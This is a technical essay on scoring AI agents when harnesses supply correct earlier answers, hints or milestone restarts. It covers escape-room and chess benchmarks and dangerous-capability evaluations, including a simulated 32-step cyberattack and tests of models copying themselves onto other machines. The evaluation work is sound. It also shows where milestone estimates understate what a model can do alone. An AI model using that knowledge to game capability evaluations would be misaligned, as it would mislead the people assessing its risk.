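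The researchers ran each of 72 items four ways: with no help, with the codebook written out as text, with a correct description of the two characters, and with both. The images and the question stayed the same. As in CritPt, the harness gave the information to every model, not only after a failure.

| Model | No help | Codebook as text | Characters described | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
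| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 33.3% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 18.1% | 95.8% | 100% |

Describing the characters for the models raised accuracy by an average of 54.6 points (95% interval 46.3 to 63.0). GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model without help, gained 75.0 points, and GPT-4.1, the strongest, gained 36.1. Writing out the codebook lowered accuracy slightly, mostly because models stopped using the required answer format. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy changed by half a point. Evidently, the models could read the codebook well enough but struggled to find and describe the characters.

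The results from CritPt and the image test are compatible because the later steps differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model gets the earlier answer right with probability *a* and completes the later step with probability *b* if it has the correct earlier answer, but never completes it otherwise. It succeeds with probability *ab* under self-carryover and *b* under oracle carryover, so its gain is

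b − ab = b(1 − a).

Giving a model the correct earlier answer raises its later score a lot only if the model often gets the earlier answer wrong and can usually do the later step. The invented cases below show how this can help either the weaker or the stronger model more.

| Later step and model | a | b | Own earlier answer | Correct earlier answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy step, weaker model | 20% | 95% | 19% | 95% | 76 |
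| Easy step, stronger model | 65% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 35 |
| Hard step, weaker model | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 |
| Hard step, stronger model | 30% | 20% | 6% | 20% | 14 |

In the image test, all three models scored near 100% at looking up codes once they had the description, so the model that started lowest gained the most. In CritPt, the weaker models usually failed the next checkpoint even when given the correct answer to the previous one. GPT-5 and o3 made better use of the answers they were given.

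If a model succeeds equally often at both steps (*a* = *b*), its gain is largest, at 25 points, when that rate is 50%. The gain shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. If current models can solve most CritPt challenges when the problems and grading are sound, they may gain less from earlier answers than models of intermediate ability, and the pattern from 2025 may no longer hold.

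The size of a gain is a poor measure of ability, because a model can gain nothing either when it didn't need the correct earlier answer or when it couldn't use it. Telling these cases apart requires the scores with and without the answer.

Giving a model the correct results of earlier steps can also show which steps it fails at. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues, 2026) used this method on ten difficult support questions about one of Hitachi's software products. It divided the task into recalling the relevant facts, drawing conclusions from them and writing the answer. Each model answered without help, with the correct facts, and with the correct conclusions. GPT-4o improved when given the facts but exceeded 90% only when given the conclusions, so both recall and reasoning had limited its performance.

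After training on the product's manuals, a Qwen model did as well without help as the untrained version did when given the correct facts. This suggests that training largely fixed the recall problem, but the trained model still answered only 39% of questions correctly.

The conclusions the researchers supplied were very close to the full answer. In their illustrative example, the conclusion includes the command to run and the items to check in its output, which is nearly everything the grader checks for. The score above 90% therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o can write up a solution someone else has worked out.

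### Correct histories in conversation tests

Tests of conversational question answering used oracle carryover for years, largely for convenience. For QuAC, a well-known dataset of this kind, one person asked questions about a passage without seeing it, and another answered from the text. A test harness then gave a model the recorded questions in order. Before each new question, the harness filled the conversation history with the recorded human answers instead of the model's own.

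Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, examined whether testing systems with the correct earlier answers ranks them correctly. People held 1,446 conversations with four systems, and human judges checked the answers. Each system also answered the recorded questions twice, first with the correct history and then with its own earlier answers. The automatic scores measure word overlap with the recorded answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the human judgments, but the rankings are.

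| System | Correct history | Own history | Correct according to human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 54.6% | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9% | 49.6% | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4% | 57.2% | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7% | 61.2% | 87.9% |

GraphFlow ranked third when given the correct history but last when using its own, and the human judges also ranked it last. Its score fell 15.3 points when it had to rely on its own answers, while the other systems' scores fell between 6.5 and 8.6 points. Only the test with the correct history produced a ranking that differed from the judges'. The difference was greater on questions that the passage could answer, where GraphFlow ranked first with the correct history but third both with its own history and according to the judges.

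GraphFlow's main weakness was failing to notice when the passage didn't contain an answer. It caught 59% of such questions when given the correct earlier answers but only 33% when given its own, so supplying the correct answers hid much of this weakness.

These were small systems that copied answers out of a text, and modern language models may rank quite differently. Even so, a test with correct histories can't measure how well a model copes with its own mistakes, and models may differ more in that than in their skill at single steps. Oracle carryover is still the fairer way to compare skill at later steps, but it can mislead users about which model to choose.

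Self-carryover also has a flaw, because the questions were written for a different conversation. In one example, the first question asks for a band's first song and the second asks "How did it fare?" If the system couldn't name a song, "it" doesn't refer to anything. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best system, and found that its own answers made 23% of the questions invalid. In most of the invalid questions, a word such as "it" had lost its meaning or the question no longer followed from the conversation. In about a sixth, the correct answer had changed.

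Li and colleagues tried to repair the unclear references by putting the missing names back into the questions. This raised ExCorD's score only from 61.2% to 61.9% and lowered GraphFlow's. The automatic repair missed about a quarter of the invalid questions, but using human-written versions that could be understood on their own made just as little difference. Unclear references therefore seem to explain little of the drop in scores when systems are given their own earlier answers instead of the correct ones.

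Designers of step-by-step tasks can avoid the problem by writing each step so that it still makes sense after a wrong answer. The third card in the five-box puzzle is written this way, since "multiply the last code by six" works for any number. A card that read "halve this even number" would not make sense if the model had carried forward an odd number such as 61.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that serve one simulated user over 25 sessions. The assistant's memory and the state of its applications carry over between sessions, and the harness doesn't correct either. With Claude Code's own memory system, the assistant succeeded in 22.4% of sessions that required tools. In a diagnostic setting called "Oracle", it succeeded in 83.9%. If that setting supplied the correct memories, as its name suggests, then most failures came from what the assistant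 had stored or retrieved rather than from an inability to do the task. Across the existing memory methods, the share of failures that involved links between memories grew from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones. A test that restored the correct memories before each session would not show this change.

### An input or an example

A correct earlier answer can help because the next step needs it as an input. It can also help by giving the model other information, such as which method to use or what form an answer should take.

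The image experiment tested almost only the effect of having correct inputs. The description of the two characters contained no codes or example lookups, so the models couldn't learn from it how to do the rest of the task. But the gain may not come entirely from having correct information. The description was also text placed just before the question, which made it easier to use than details scattered over 16 images. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant text of similar length in some runs, or supplying the information earlier.

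According to CritPt, oracle carryover, which gives the model the correct earlier answers, can remove the effect of earlier errors or test whether a model can use related answers as hints. Some checkpoints are intermediate steps in a derivation, and the next calculation may need their results. Others are simpler versions of the full problem, such as a one-dimensional case before one with more dimensions. The full problem doesn't require the simpler answer as an input, but the model can use it to check its work, because a correct general formula must reduce to it.

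In the public example about quantum computing, the first checkpoint requires the model to calculate how closely a circuit's output matches the intended state when its components sometimes fail. The second requires the same measure for the encoded information, after discarding runs in which the code detected an error. By the published formulas, the second answer is the first divided by the share of runs kept, so the first answer is a direct input. The third checkpoint concerns a different circuit, so the second answer can serve only as an example of the method.

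Neither kind of help had a visible effect on this challenge. Across five runs of each of the 12 model configurations, models solved the second checkpoint in 24 of 60 runs with their own earlier answers and 20 of 60 with the correct one. They solved the third in 8 and 7 runs, respectively. Several models had little to gain on the second checkpoint. For example, o3 and o4-mini had solved the first checkpoint in every run, so the supplied answer only confirmed theirs. One challenge is too little to show a general pattern, but it shows why an average gain can't distinguish the two kinds of help.

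An evaluator could separate them by giving different groups of runs different information. In the five-box puzzle, one group would receive only the number 66 before box 3. Another would receive a solved example with a different number, such as 70, whose prime factors 2, 5 and 7 add up to 14, and would still have to carry forward its own code. If box 3 became easier only for the first group, the model needed the input. If the second group did better on a later box that also asked for prime factors, the model had learned something from the example.

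Learning of this kind may matter more for current models than for those tested on CritPt in 2025. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. That experiment tested learning from practice, not from supplied answers, but a model that can learn from its own games may also learn from a series of correct answers. If so, its scores on later steps would partly reflect what it had learned from those answers.

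## What happens when help arrives only after a model is stuck?

Oracle carryover helps every model, including those that didn't need it. Some game benchmarks provide help only once a model is stuck, which is closer to revealing an answer after K failures, although they count idle actions instead of wrong answers. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly useful for showing how such rules work.

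### Games that every model finishes

EscapeBench has 36 text-based escape games, in which an agent searches rooms, collects tools and works out unusual ways to use them. Qian and colleagues count an action as progress if it collects a new tool or completes a key step required for the escape. After 50 consecutive actions without progress, the agent receives a "hint" that specifies where to go next and exactly what to do there. The hint stays until the agent has done it. This is an answer reveal because it leaves the agent nothing to work out.

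Assisted completion is therefore 100% for every model, as it was for the five boxes. Qian and colleagues compare models by the number of hints, the total number of steps, and the share of key steps and tools that a model gets before its first hint.

| Player | Hints per game | Steps per game | Progress before first hint | Steps spent waiting for hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 29.0% | 449 (65%) |
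| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 24.8% | 515 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 6.5% | 1,610 (83%) |
| Average human | 4.3 | 258 | 59.7% | Unknown |

The last column is the number of hints multiplied by 50, not a published result. The word "consecutive" implies that the counter restarts whenever the agent makes progress, so each hint follows 50 actions that made no progress by this definition.

Waiting takes up most of the steps, so the total mostly reflects how many hints a model needed and how many idle actions the designers required before each hint. Outside the waiting periods, GPT-4o took 209 steps per game and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 242, so Claude finished sooner only because it needed fewer hints. If the harness had stepped in after 20 idle actions and each model had still needed the same number of hints, GPT-4o would have finished in about 415 steps and Claude in 421.

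People probably didn't have to wait 50 actions for each hint, as the models did. Waiting that long would have taken up 217 of their 258 steps. The remaining 41 were probably too few to finish a game, which has about 34 key steps and 25 tools to collect, each normally taking at least one action. Qian and colleagues describe the players' experience with escape rooms but not when they received hints. If people got help sooner than the models, that explains part of their lead in total steps.

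Progress before the first hint is the only one of these scores that describes unassisted work, but it leaves out everything after that hint. Qian and colleagues tested Foresight, a module that suggests uses for new tools, with and without Reflection, a module that keeps a list of unsolved tasks. On games of normal difficulty, GPT-4o got further before its first hint with Foresight alone (48.9%) than with both modules (44.6%), but it needed more hints over the whole game (7.2 versus 5.0).

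Hint counts can also help diagnose where a model struggles. GPT-4o needed hints for 24% of the key steps but only 9% of the tools, which an agent can often find just by exploring. However, when several actions are possible at once, the harness always names the first one in the designers' solution that the model hasn't completed, even though the model may have been close to solving a different one.

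### The same agent with and without hints

*VisEscape* comes closest to comparing runs with and without a reveal. Each of its 20 rooms has a fixed sequence of checkpoints, 8.4 on average. After an agent has been stuck for 30 steps, it receives a message about the next checkpoint. If the checkpoint is a lock, the message includes the code. Otherwise, it names the action, such as unlocking the wardrobe with the key. The agent then only has to carry out the instruction, without solving the puzzle.

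Each model played every room three times with hints and three times without, using the same memory and reasoning modules and the same 300-step limit. These are the results for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Escaped without hints | Escaped with hints | Hint-assisted completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.0% | 71.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.3% | 66.7% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.7% | 90.0% | 18.9% |
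| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 95.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7% | 46.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.3% | 61.7% | 30.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-4o overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro when the models were given hints. Without hints, Gemini escaped in 15 of 60 runs and GPT-4o in 8, a gap that could be chance. With hints, GPT-4o escaped in 57 runs and Gemini in 43, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

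Hints also separated the four of ten models that had tied for last. None of the four ever escaped without help, but with hints their success rates ranged from 8.3% to 66.7%. An evaluator who saw only the unassisted scores would have had no reason to prefer InternVL2.5-38B to the other three.

The hint-assisted completion rate is the share of a model's completed checkpoints for which it had a hint. (The denominator can't be all checkpoints, because LLaVA-v1.6-34B has a rate of 65.0% but completed only 34.8% of all checkpoints.) This rate can differ between models with the same success rate. InternVL2.5-38B and Gemini 2.0 Flash both escaped in 66.7% of runs with hints, but InternVL had hints for 42% of the checkpoints it completed and Gemini for 25%.

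Multiplying the share of checkpoints a model completed by the share of those it completed without a hint gives a rough estimate of how much it did unaided in the assisted runs. GPT-4o completed 97.4% of checkpoints, 20.7% of them with hints, so it completed about 0.974 × (1 − 0.207) = 77% of all checkpoints without a hint.

| Model | Checkpoints completed in runs without hints | Checkpoints completed without a hint in assisted runs (estimate) |
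|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.2% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 77% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 6.2% | 46% |

On average, helping GPT-4o with fewer than two checkpoints per room raised the number it completed by itself from 2.4 to 6.5. This strongly supports the main argument for reveals, that one early failure can hide a lot of later skill. However, some later checkpoints may have been easy, and the model may have learned something about how the rooms work from earlier hints.

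In a separate test, models saw the clue and the lock together for one visual puzzle from each room. GPT-4o solved 13 of the 20 puzzles on its first try when it reasoned before answering, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 8. In the full rooms, GPT-4o opened only 26% of the locks, although that figure counts locks it never reached as unopened. It seems to have had more trouble finding the right clue and connecting it to the lock than working out the code. A hint containing the code removes all these difficulties at once, so we can't tell from the score with hints which of them mattered.

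The comparison is an imperfect test of a reveal because the agent's prompt template mentions hint messages, so the model may have expected help. The trigger also differs from K failed attempts, since an agent can spend 30 steps wandering without trying a code. No published study seems to have compared runs with and without a reveal after a fixed number of wrong answers while keeping everything else the same. *Memphis* (2026) compared runs with and without a hint in a simulated job of getting lamps made. The hint raised an agent's average from 1.0 lamps to 9.2, but the agent got it whether or not it had failed.

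### When a hint isn't enough

The messages in *EscapeBench* and *VisEscape* contain the required action. *FlashAdventure* also used weaker hints, in a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two games. In the Sherlock Holmes game, hints raised the number of milestones the agent reached from one to all six. Many of these hints named the action, such as going to Main Street and talking to the newspaper vendor. In Computer Office Escape, the harness gave hints every 50 turns, but the agent never reached the first milestone.

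The first hint in that game told the agent to look at the pattern of the books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer. This explains the method, but the agent must still recognise the pattern, which may be what it couldn't do. The researchers likewise concluded that hints didn't overcome the model's difficulty with complex patterns. The two games differ in more than their hints, so the test can't establish how much the wording mattered. But it shows that scheduled help doesn't guarantee that a run will continue, unless the hints eventually give the answer.

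### How long should the harness wait?

If the harness waits only a short time before stepping in, it helps models that would soon have succeeded on their own, but if it waits a long time, a model that can't succeed without help can use up the budget.

Suppose that a model gets stuck at several steps. At half of them, it has a 5% chance of solving the step with each action. At the other half, it has no chance. If the harness waits for *W* idle actions, the model will still be stuck at a solvable step with probability 0.95ᵂ, and the help it gets there is unnecessary in the sense that it would eventually have solved the step. The average number of actions before the model either solves a step or gets help is

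½ × (1 − 0.95ᵂ) / 0.05 + ½ × W.

| Waiting threshold | Solvable steps where the model gets help anyway | Average actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 9 |
| 30 | 21% | 23 |
| 50 | 8% | 34 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 avoids very little unnecessary help but nearly doubles the number of actions used. With eight such steps, a run would use 274 actions on average at a threshold of 50 and would need 480 at a threshold of 100. If runs were limited to 300 actions, many would be unfinished at the higher threshold, and some of those failures would be due to the wait for help.

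The best threshold depends on how often models recover by themselves, which evaluators can measure in runs without help. In EscapeBench, Qian and colleagues found that models rarely made progress after 15 idle actions. The basic agent kept only its last 10 steps in memory, so by the 50th idle action it could easily repeat any of the first 40. A threshold of 20 idle actions would probably have given little unnecessary help, and it would have cut about 309 of GPT-4o's 724 steps.

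When a run has a step limit, the threshold for giving a hint also caps the number of hints. In an average room in *VisEscape*, a model that needed a hint at every checkpoint would spend about 252 steps waiting. The shortest solution takes 27 steps on average, so the model could just finish within the 300-step limit. If the harness waited for 50 steps before each hint, only five hints could arrive in time, which is too few for a room with eight checkpoints. Success with hints would then depend partly on whether a model needed five hints or six.

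The threshold must also suit the normal pace of the game. People in *VisEscape* needed six or seven steps per checkpoint, so 30 steps without progress are a good sign that a player is stuck. In the Sherlock Holmes game in *FlashAdventure*, people took an average of 637 steps to reach six milestones, or about 106 steps each. The harness gave a hint after 100 steps without a milestone, so an agent playing as well as an average person would often have received help while making normal progress.

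This problem comes from defining progress by rare milestones. EscapeBench has the opposite problem, because collecting any new tool restarts the counter. An agent that keeps finding tools can postpone help for a long time without solving the puzzle that blocks its way.

*M-Plan* (2026) describes an agent whose own hint module responds to repeated or invalid actions rather than to a count of idle steps. In household and shopping tasks, any repeated action triggers a hint. In planning puzzles, where a good solution may repeat an action, only an immediate repetition or an invalid action triggers one. The module pauses if it would give the same hint again. An evaluation harness could use the same triggers. They would catch an agent in a loop much sooner than a 50-step rule, but would miss one that keeps trying new, valid actions without making progress.

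Help can come much sooner in training. *InfoFlow* (2025) trains a search agent and, if the agent hasn't finished after five turns, replaces its search with prepared queries that lead past the difficult part. It does this to produce more successful runs for the model to learn from. An evaluator who used the same rule would learn little about what the model could have found alone.

### Illegal moves in board games

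Harnesses for board games face a similar problem when a model keeps choosing illegal moves, because the game can't continue without a legal one. Many harnesses end the game. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a model loses if it fails to choose a valid action in three attempts in a turn, or if it goes ten turns of conversation without making a move. *ChessArena* (2025) allows five retries, with an instruction after an illegal move, before awarding the game to the opponent.

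Allowing six attempts at a move instead of three can greatly reduce forfeits, especially if a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model's first attempt at each move is illegal 10% of the time, and after an illegal attempt the next one is illegal 50% of the time. With three attempts, it forfeits on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of moves, so it would forfeit 64% of games that require 40 moves from it. With six attempts, it would forfeit 12%. If each attempt instead had an independent 10% chance of being illegal, the model would forfeit only 4% of games even with three attempts.

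Very small models tend to repeat illegal moves. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. On average, recording an illegal move and its error message in the transcript made the model more likely to choose that move, mainly because it could copy the move's text. Four models showed this effect clearly, and one showed the opposite. Telling the models not to repeat a failed move had no effect. Describing the failure without writing out the move removed most of the problem on average, and this is an easy change to make to a harness.

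In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), 12 models played Chinese chess endgames from winning positions against a strong engine. A model lost if it made more than three illegal moves in a row. In one setting, the model saw the board and a list of legal moves after every turn. In the other, it had to work out the position from the record of moves. Models lost 2.7% of games through invalid or missing actions in the first setting and 27.6% in the second, although the prompts also differed.

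Four models (Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen 3.7 Max, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) recovered from at least 88% of rejected actions in both settings. Without the board, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5%, so more retries would have done little for the two models that needed them most. A more lenient forfeit rule would also have produced few extra wins, since the models won only 4.2% of games on average even when shown the board and the legal moves. Such a rule could matter much more in full games between evenly matched players, where a forfeit can turn a winning position into a loss.

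The harness can also replace the illegal move. *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), a system for playing five-in-a-row, has the model score the legal squares at and around its chosen square, then plays the one with the highest score. Asking the model to think again until it found a legal square had led to endless loops as the board filled up. In an evaluation, replacing the move would be a change of state. The game could continue and the evaluator could assess later moves, but the result would no longer depend on the model alone. If a chess engine supplied the replacement, the harness would in effect reveal a good answer each time the model broke the rules.

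Forfeits also affect scores other than wins. *LLM CHESS* measures how often a model blunders per move. When illegal moves end games early, the late moves in that average come only from games in which the model kept track of the board. Hard puzzles similarly drop out of runs that end at the first failure.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared forfeiting, skipping and replacing moves in otherwise identical games. An evaluator could do this by saving each game when the model reaches its limit of illegal moves, recording the forfeit, and then continuing from the saved position under each of the other rules. The versions would share the same moves up to that point, so any difference between their results would come from the rule and from chance in later play.

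## Can assisted runs predict what a model would do alone?

Continuing from a saved position is also useful when a model never finishes a task. Safety evaluators test whether models can complete dangerous tasks, such as long cyberattacks, without human help. If a model fails every time, its unassisted completion rate is zero, whether it got stuck at the start or just before the end. Evaluators want to know how close it came, because a slightly better model, or the same model with many more tries, might succeed.

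AISI has tested models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single run completed 22 steps, so no run finished the attack. By May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The step counts showed progress while the completion rate was still zero, but there is no obvious way to convert an average of 9.8 steps into a probability of finishing.

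A low completion rate can also suggest the wrong weakness. In one security task from *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly never reached the state it was supposed to reuse, which made it seem bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier in a run.

### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate very small chances of success. The evaluator divides a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The harness runs the agent several times on each milestone, using oracle carryover with a clean record, so each run starts from a prepared state in which all the earlier milestones are complete. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates, as in the calculation of unassisted completion for the five boxes.

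Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it finishes one run in 400. In 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance of no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each milestone 100 times, the agent should pass each about five times. This takes 200 milestone attempts instead of about 105, but it cuts the standard error of the estimated success rate from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers estimate rare structural failures in a similar way.

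### Forty failures and one in 2,700

One of the tasks had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these results, Phuong and colleagues put the chance that a complete attempt would succeed below one in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains that this figure is the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian interval. The interval assumes that, before any testing, each milestone's success rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of the others.

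Under that assumption, the probability that a milestone's true success rate is above *x* after ten failures is (1 − x)¹¹. Setting this to 2.5% gives

x = 1 − 0.025^(1/11) = 28.5%.

The correct 97.5% upper limit for the product of the four milestone rates is the value that the product has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. An evaluator can approximate it by drawing a plausible rate for each milestone, multiplying the four, repeating this many times, and taking the highest result left after discarding the top 2.5%. Multiplying the four separate upper limits instead gives 0.285⁴, which is about 0.66%, or one in 150, and 18 times the published bound. This is far higher than a 97.5% limit needs to be, because it describes a model that is at its upper limit on all four milestones at once. The chance that all four rates exceed their limits is 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million.

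Forty failed attempts at the complete task would support a much weaker claim. With the same kind of prior, the upper limit would be 8.6%, or about one in 12, and lowering it to one in 2,700 would take almost 10,000 failures. The milestone method gets its stronger result by assuming that the task is a chain of four steps with unrelated success rates.

The prior also strongly affects the upper limit. Before the model has run, independent uniform priors on four milestones imply an upper limit of 34% for the whole task, and priors on eight would imply 3%. An evaluator could therefore lower the limit by dividing the same task into more milestones, without learning anything about the model.

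### Counting an expert's help in bits

For milestones that a model can't pass, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. Each time the agent has to act, the model proposes several possible actions, and the harness sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If it is number *i* on the list, the help costs

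log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

Picking the top suggestion adds 1 bit to the total, picking the second adds 2.6 and picking the tenth adds 6.8. The evaluator converts a total of b bits into a probability of 2^(−b). A run in which the expert picks the first suggestion and then the third would get ½ × 1/12, or one in 24. This method is closer to a hint than to an answer reveal because the expert never writes an action. The model must be able to produce the right action, but the expert recognises it.

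In its report on the open model *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind used both measures in ten tests of whether a model could set up copies of itself on other machines.

| Model | Tasks finished alone | Milestones passed | Expert help for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

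The models tie on completion, but ranking them by milestones or by bits gives the same order. The bits are useless as a forecast, because under the conversion rule 11,046 bits would mean a one in 10³³²⁵ chance of finishing all ten tasks.

The rule produces such numbers because it counts every action as at least one bit, even if nearly anything the model might do would work. An agent that would carry out ten easy actions without a mistake gets a probability of at most one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues show that changing the conversion rule cannot fix this. Adding trivial actions to an easy task can raise its bit count to that of a hard task while barely changing the model's chance of finishing.

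They also tried the measure on ten harmless tasks, with 16 suggestions per action and three assisted runs per task. Its estimates of how often the model would succeed alone were too low every time. GPT-3.5 finished a simple doubling task alone in 96% of runs, but the estimate from expert help was 0.4%. The estimates were too low even though failed assisted runs were left out, which can only have raised them. Bits may still be useful for comparing models on one task with one expert.

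### Routes that the milestones leave out

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on the same ten tasks. The tasks involved programming, files, mathematics and logic. Each had two to eight milestones and was designed to be sequential. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times, then compared the milestone estimate with how often the agent finished the whole task.

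Strict grading of the complete runs required the right value at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only the right final answer. These are six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Finished, strict grading | Finished, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
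| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

The true rate fell outside the interval on only one task with strict grading, but on seven with outcome grading, each time above the upper limit. Two of those seven misses were by less than two points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. The other five are harder to attribute to chance. The agent script task most resembles a dangerous capability test, because success was rare, and its estimate was too low by a factor of 30, although that figure is based on three successes.

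The method misses runs that reach the correct result by another route. An agent may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one, or get an intermediate value wrong and still finish correctly. Suppose a model has a 6.5% chance of opening all five boxes in order and, when that fails, a 10% chance of finding a spare key to box 5. It opens box 5 in 15.9% of runs, but the milestone estimate is 6.5%. More open-ended tasks have more alternative routes, and an evaluator can't list them all in advance. The figure of one in 2,700 therefore applies to a single route through the task.

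### Prepared states can be too clean

The experiment could not detect an error in the other direction. Højmark and colleagues started each later milestone from the state left by a randomly chosen successful run of the agent itself, including any mess. Phuong and colleagues started theirs from a solution written by a person. An agent may do better when it continues from an expert's tidy work than from its own, and multiplying its success rates on the milestones would then overstate what it can do alone.

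Software projects offer some evidence, since agents have to build on their own code. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), agents add a series of features to a project. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 80% or higher when each milestone started from a correct version of the code, and a best score of 38.03% in continuous work. This gap does not yet prove that milestone estimates are too high, because the continuous score includes milestones that came after a failure, while the estimation method already counts a failure as the end of the run.

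*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two effects. It tested seven models on 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the harness correctly repaired all earlier bugs before each new one, and 36.5% when they inherited their own repairs. In one set of runs, models failed on later bugs 663 times. In 318 of those cases, the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since agents' results vary from run to run.

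The share of chains in which agents fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Apparently, most of the damage follows an earlier failure, and an agent that has fixed the earlier bugs usually leaves code it can work with.

Multiplying average success rates can also overestimate how often a model would complete a chain alone. In the same results, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs when it started from correct code. Multiplying these averages predicts that it would complete 32.7% of chains. It completed 22.7% when it continued from its own code and 23.7% when it was given correct code each time, so starting from correct code explains only one of the ten percentage points of overestimate. The rest comes mainly from multiplying averages across chains whose bugs differ in difficulty. Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the rates within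 each task before averaging across tasks.

Starting from a clean state matters more when an agent's earlier work looks finished but isn't. In *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five models took over work that another agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the typical inherited version passed 98.4% of those tests, yet the models' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started from nothing. In most of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. If a milestone's grader misses a small flaw like this, an agent in a real run carries it into the next milestone, while an agent tested on that milestone from a clean state starts without it.

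### One attempt or many

The bound of one in 2,700 applies to a single complete attempt, but someone misusing a model could let it try thousands of times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what can be inferred from a record with no successes about a campaign of *B* attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. They found that the answer depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

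In the box puzzle, a wrong code might relock every box or leave the opened ones open. If each of *k* milestones has the same small success rate *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly Bpᵏ when a failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! when it erases none. With four milestones, a 1% success rate and 20 attempts, the exact chance is about one in 6 million if failures erase all progress and one in 23,000 if they erase none.

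The number of failed test runs that an evaluator needs differs just as sharply. To show that the risk over the campaign is at most ε, with a probability of at most α of wrongly certifying an unsafe model, the evaluator needs about

ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k)

failures if the agent loses all progress each time, and about

ln(1/α) × B / (k! ε)^(1/k)

if it keeps its progress. The paper proves that, when the risk is very small, no valid method can do appreciably better, and that in these two cases the best design divides the runs equally among the milestones. For four milestones, a million attempts, a risk of one in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, the evaluator needs about 1,200 failures in one case and 16 million in the other.

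Applied to the record of forty failures, the same reasoning gives these limits for keeping the risk at or below 1%.

| What a failure costs | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 (185 with a computer-assisted proof) |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

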